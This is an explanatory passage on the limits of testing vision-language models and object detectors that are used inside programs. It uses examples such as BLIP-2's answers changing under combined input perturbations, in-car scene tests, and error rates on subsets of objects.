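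No comparable test exists for a general question-answering call, because the question can be anything. BLIP-2's score on GQA is an average over GQA's questions, and a program may send it a quite different question. Small changes to the input can also combine in unexpected ways. In an example from *M³-Test* (2026), BLIP-2 correctly locates a mouse pad when either the picture is slightly compressed or the question contains a typo ("sode" for "side"). With both changes, its answer changes from "left" to "middle".

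A designer can make a general model testable by restricting the questions it is asked. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) does roughly this by checking models on specific features of car interiors. Several systems most often misjudged which way a baby seat faces, while GPT-5-Chat most often mistook happy people for serious ones. Someone who knows that a model misjudges baby seats can stop using it for them and keep using it for other features.

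Testing a detector alone also has limits, because its errors may depend on the surrounding picture or on earlier steps. Suppose the network for Red classifies 95% of all objects correctly, but all its mistakes are on metal objects, which make up a fifth of the total. In a program that first selects the metal objects and then picks out the red ones, the network is wrong 25% of the time, so its accuracy over all objects doesn't apply to this program. A detector that does well on whole photographs may also do badly on tight crops from an earlier step.

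A designer can reduce this problem by testing metal and rubber objects separately, but only if they already suspect that the difference matters. Execution traces help because they contain the crops and objects that each detector received. The designer can label a sample of these and measure the detector's error rate on the inputs that programs give it. This method is less useful for a general question-answering call, because the next program may contain a question unlike any in the sample.
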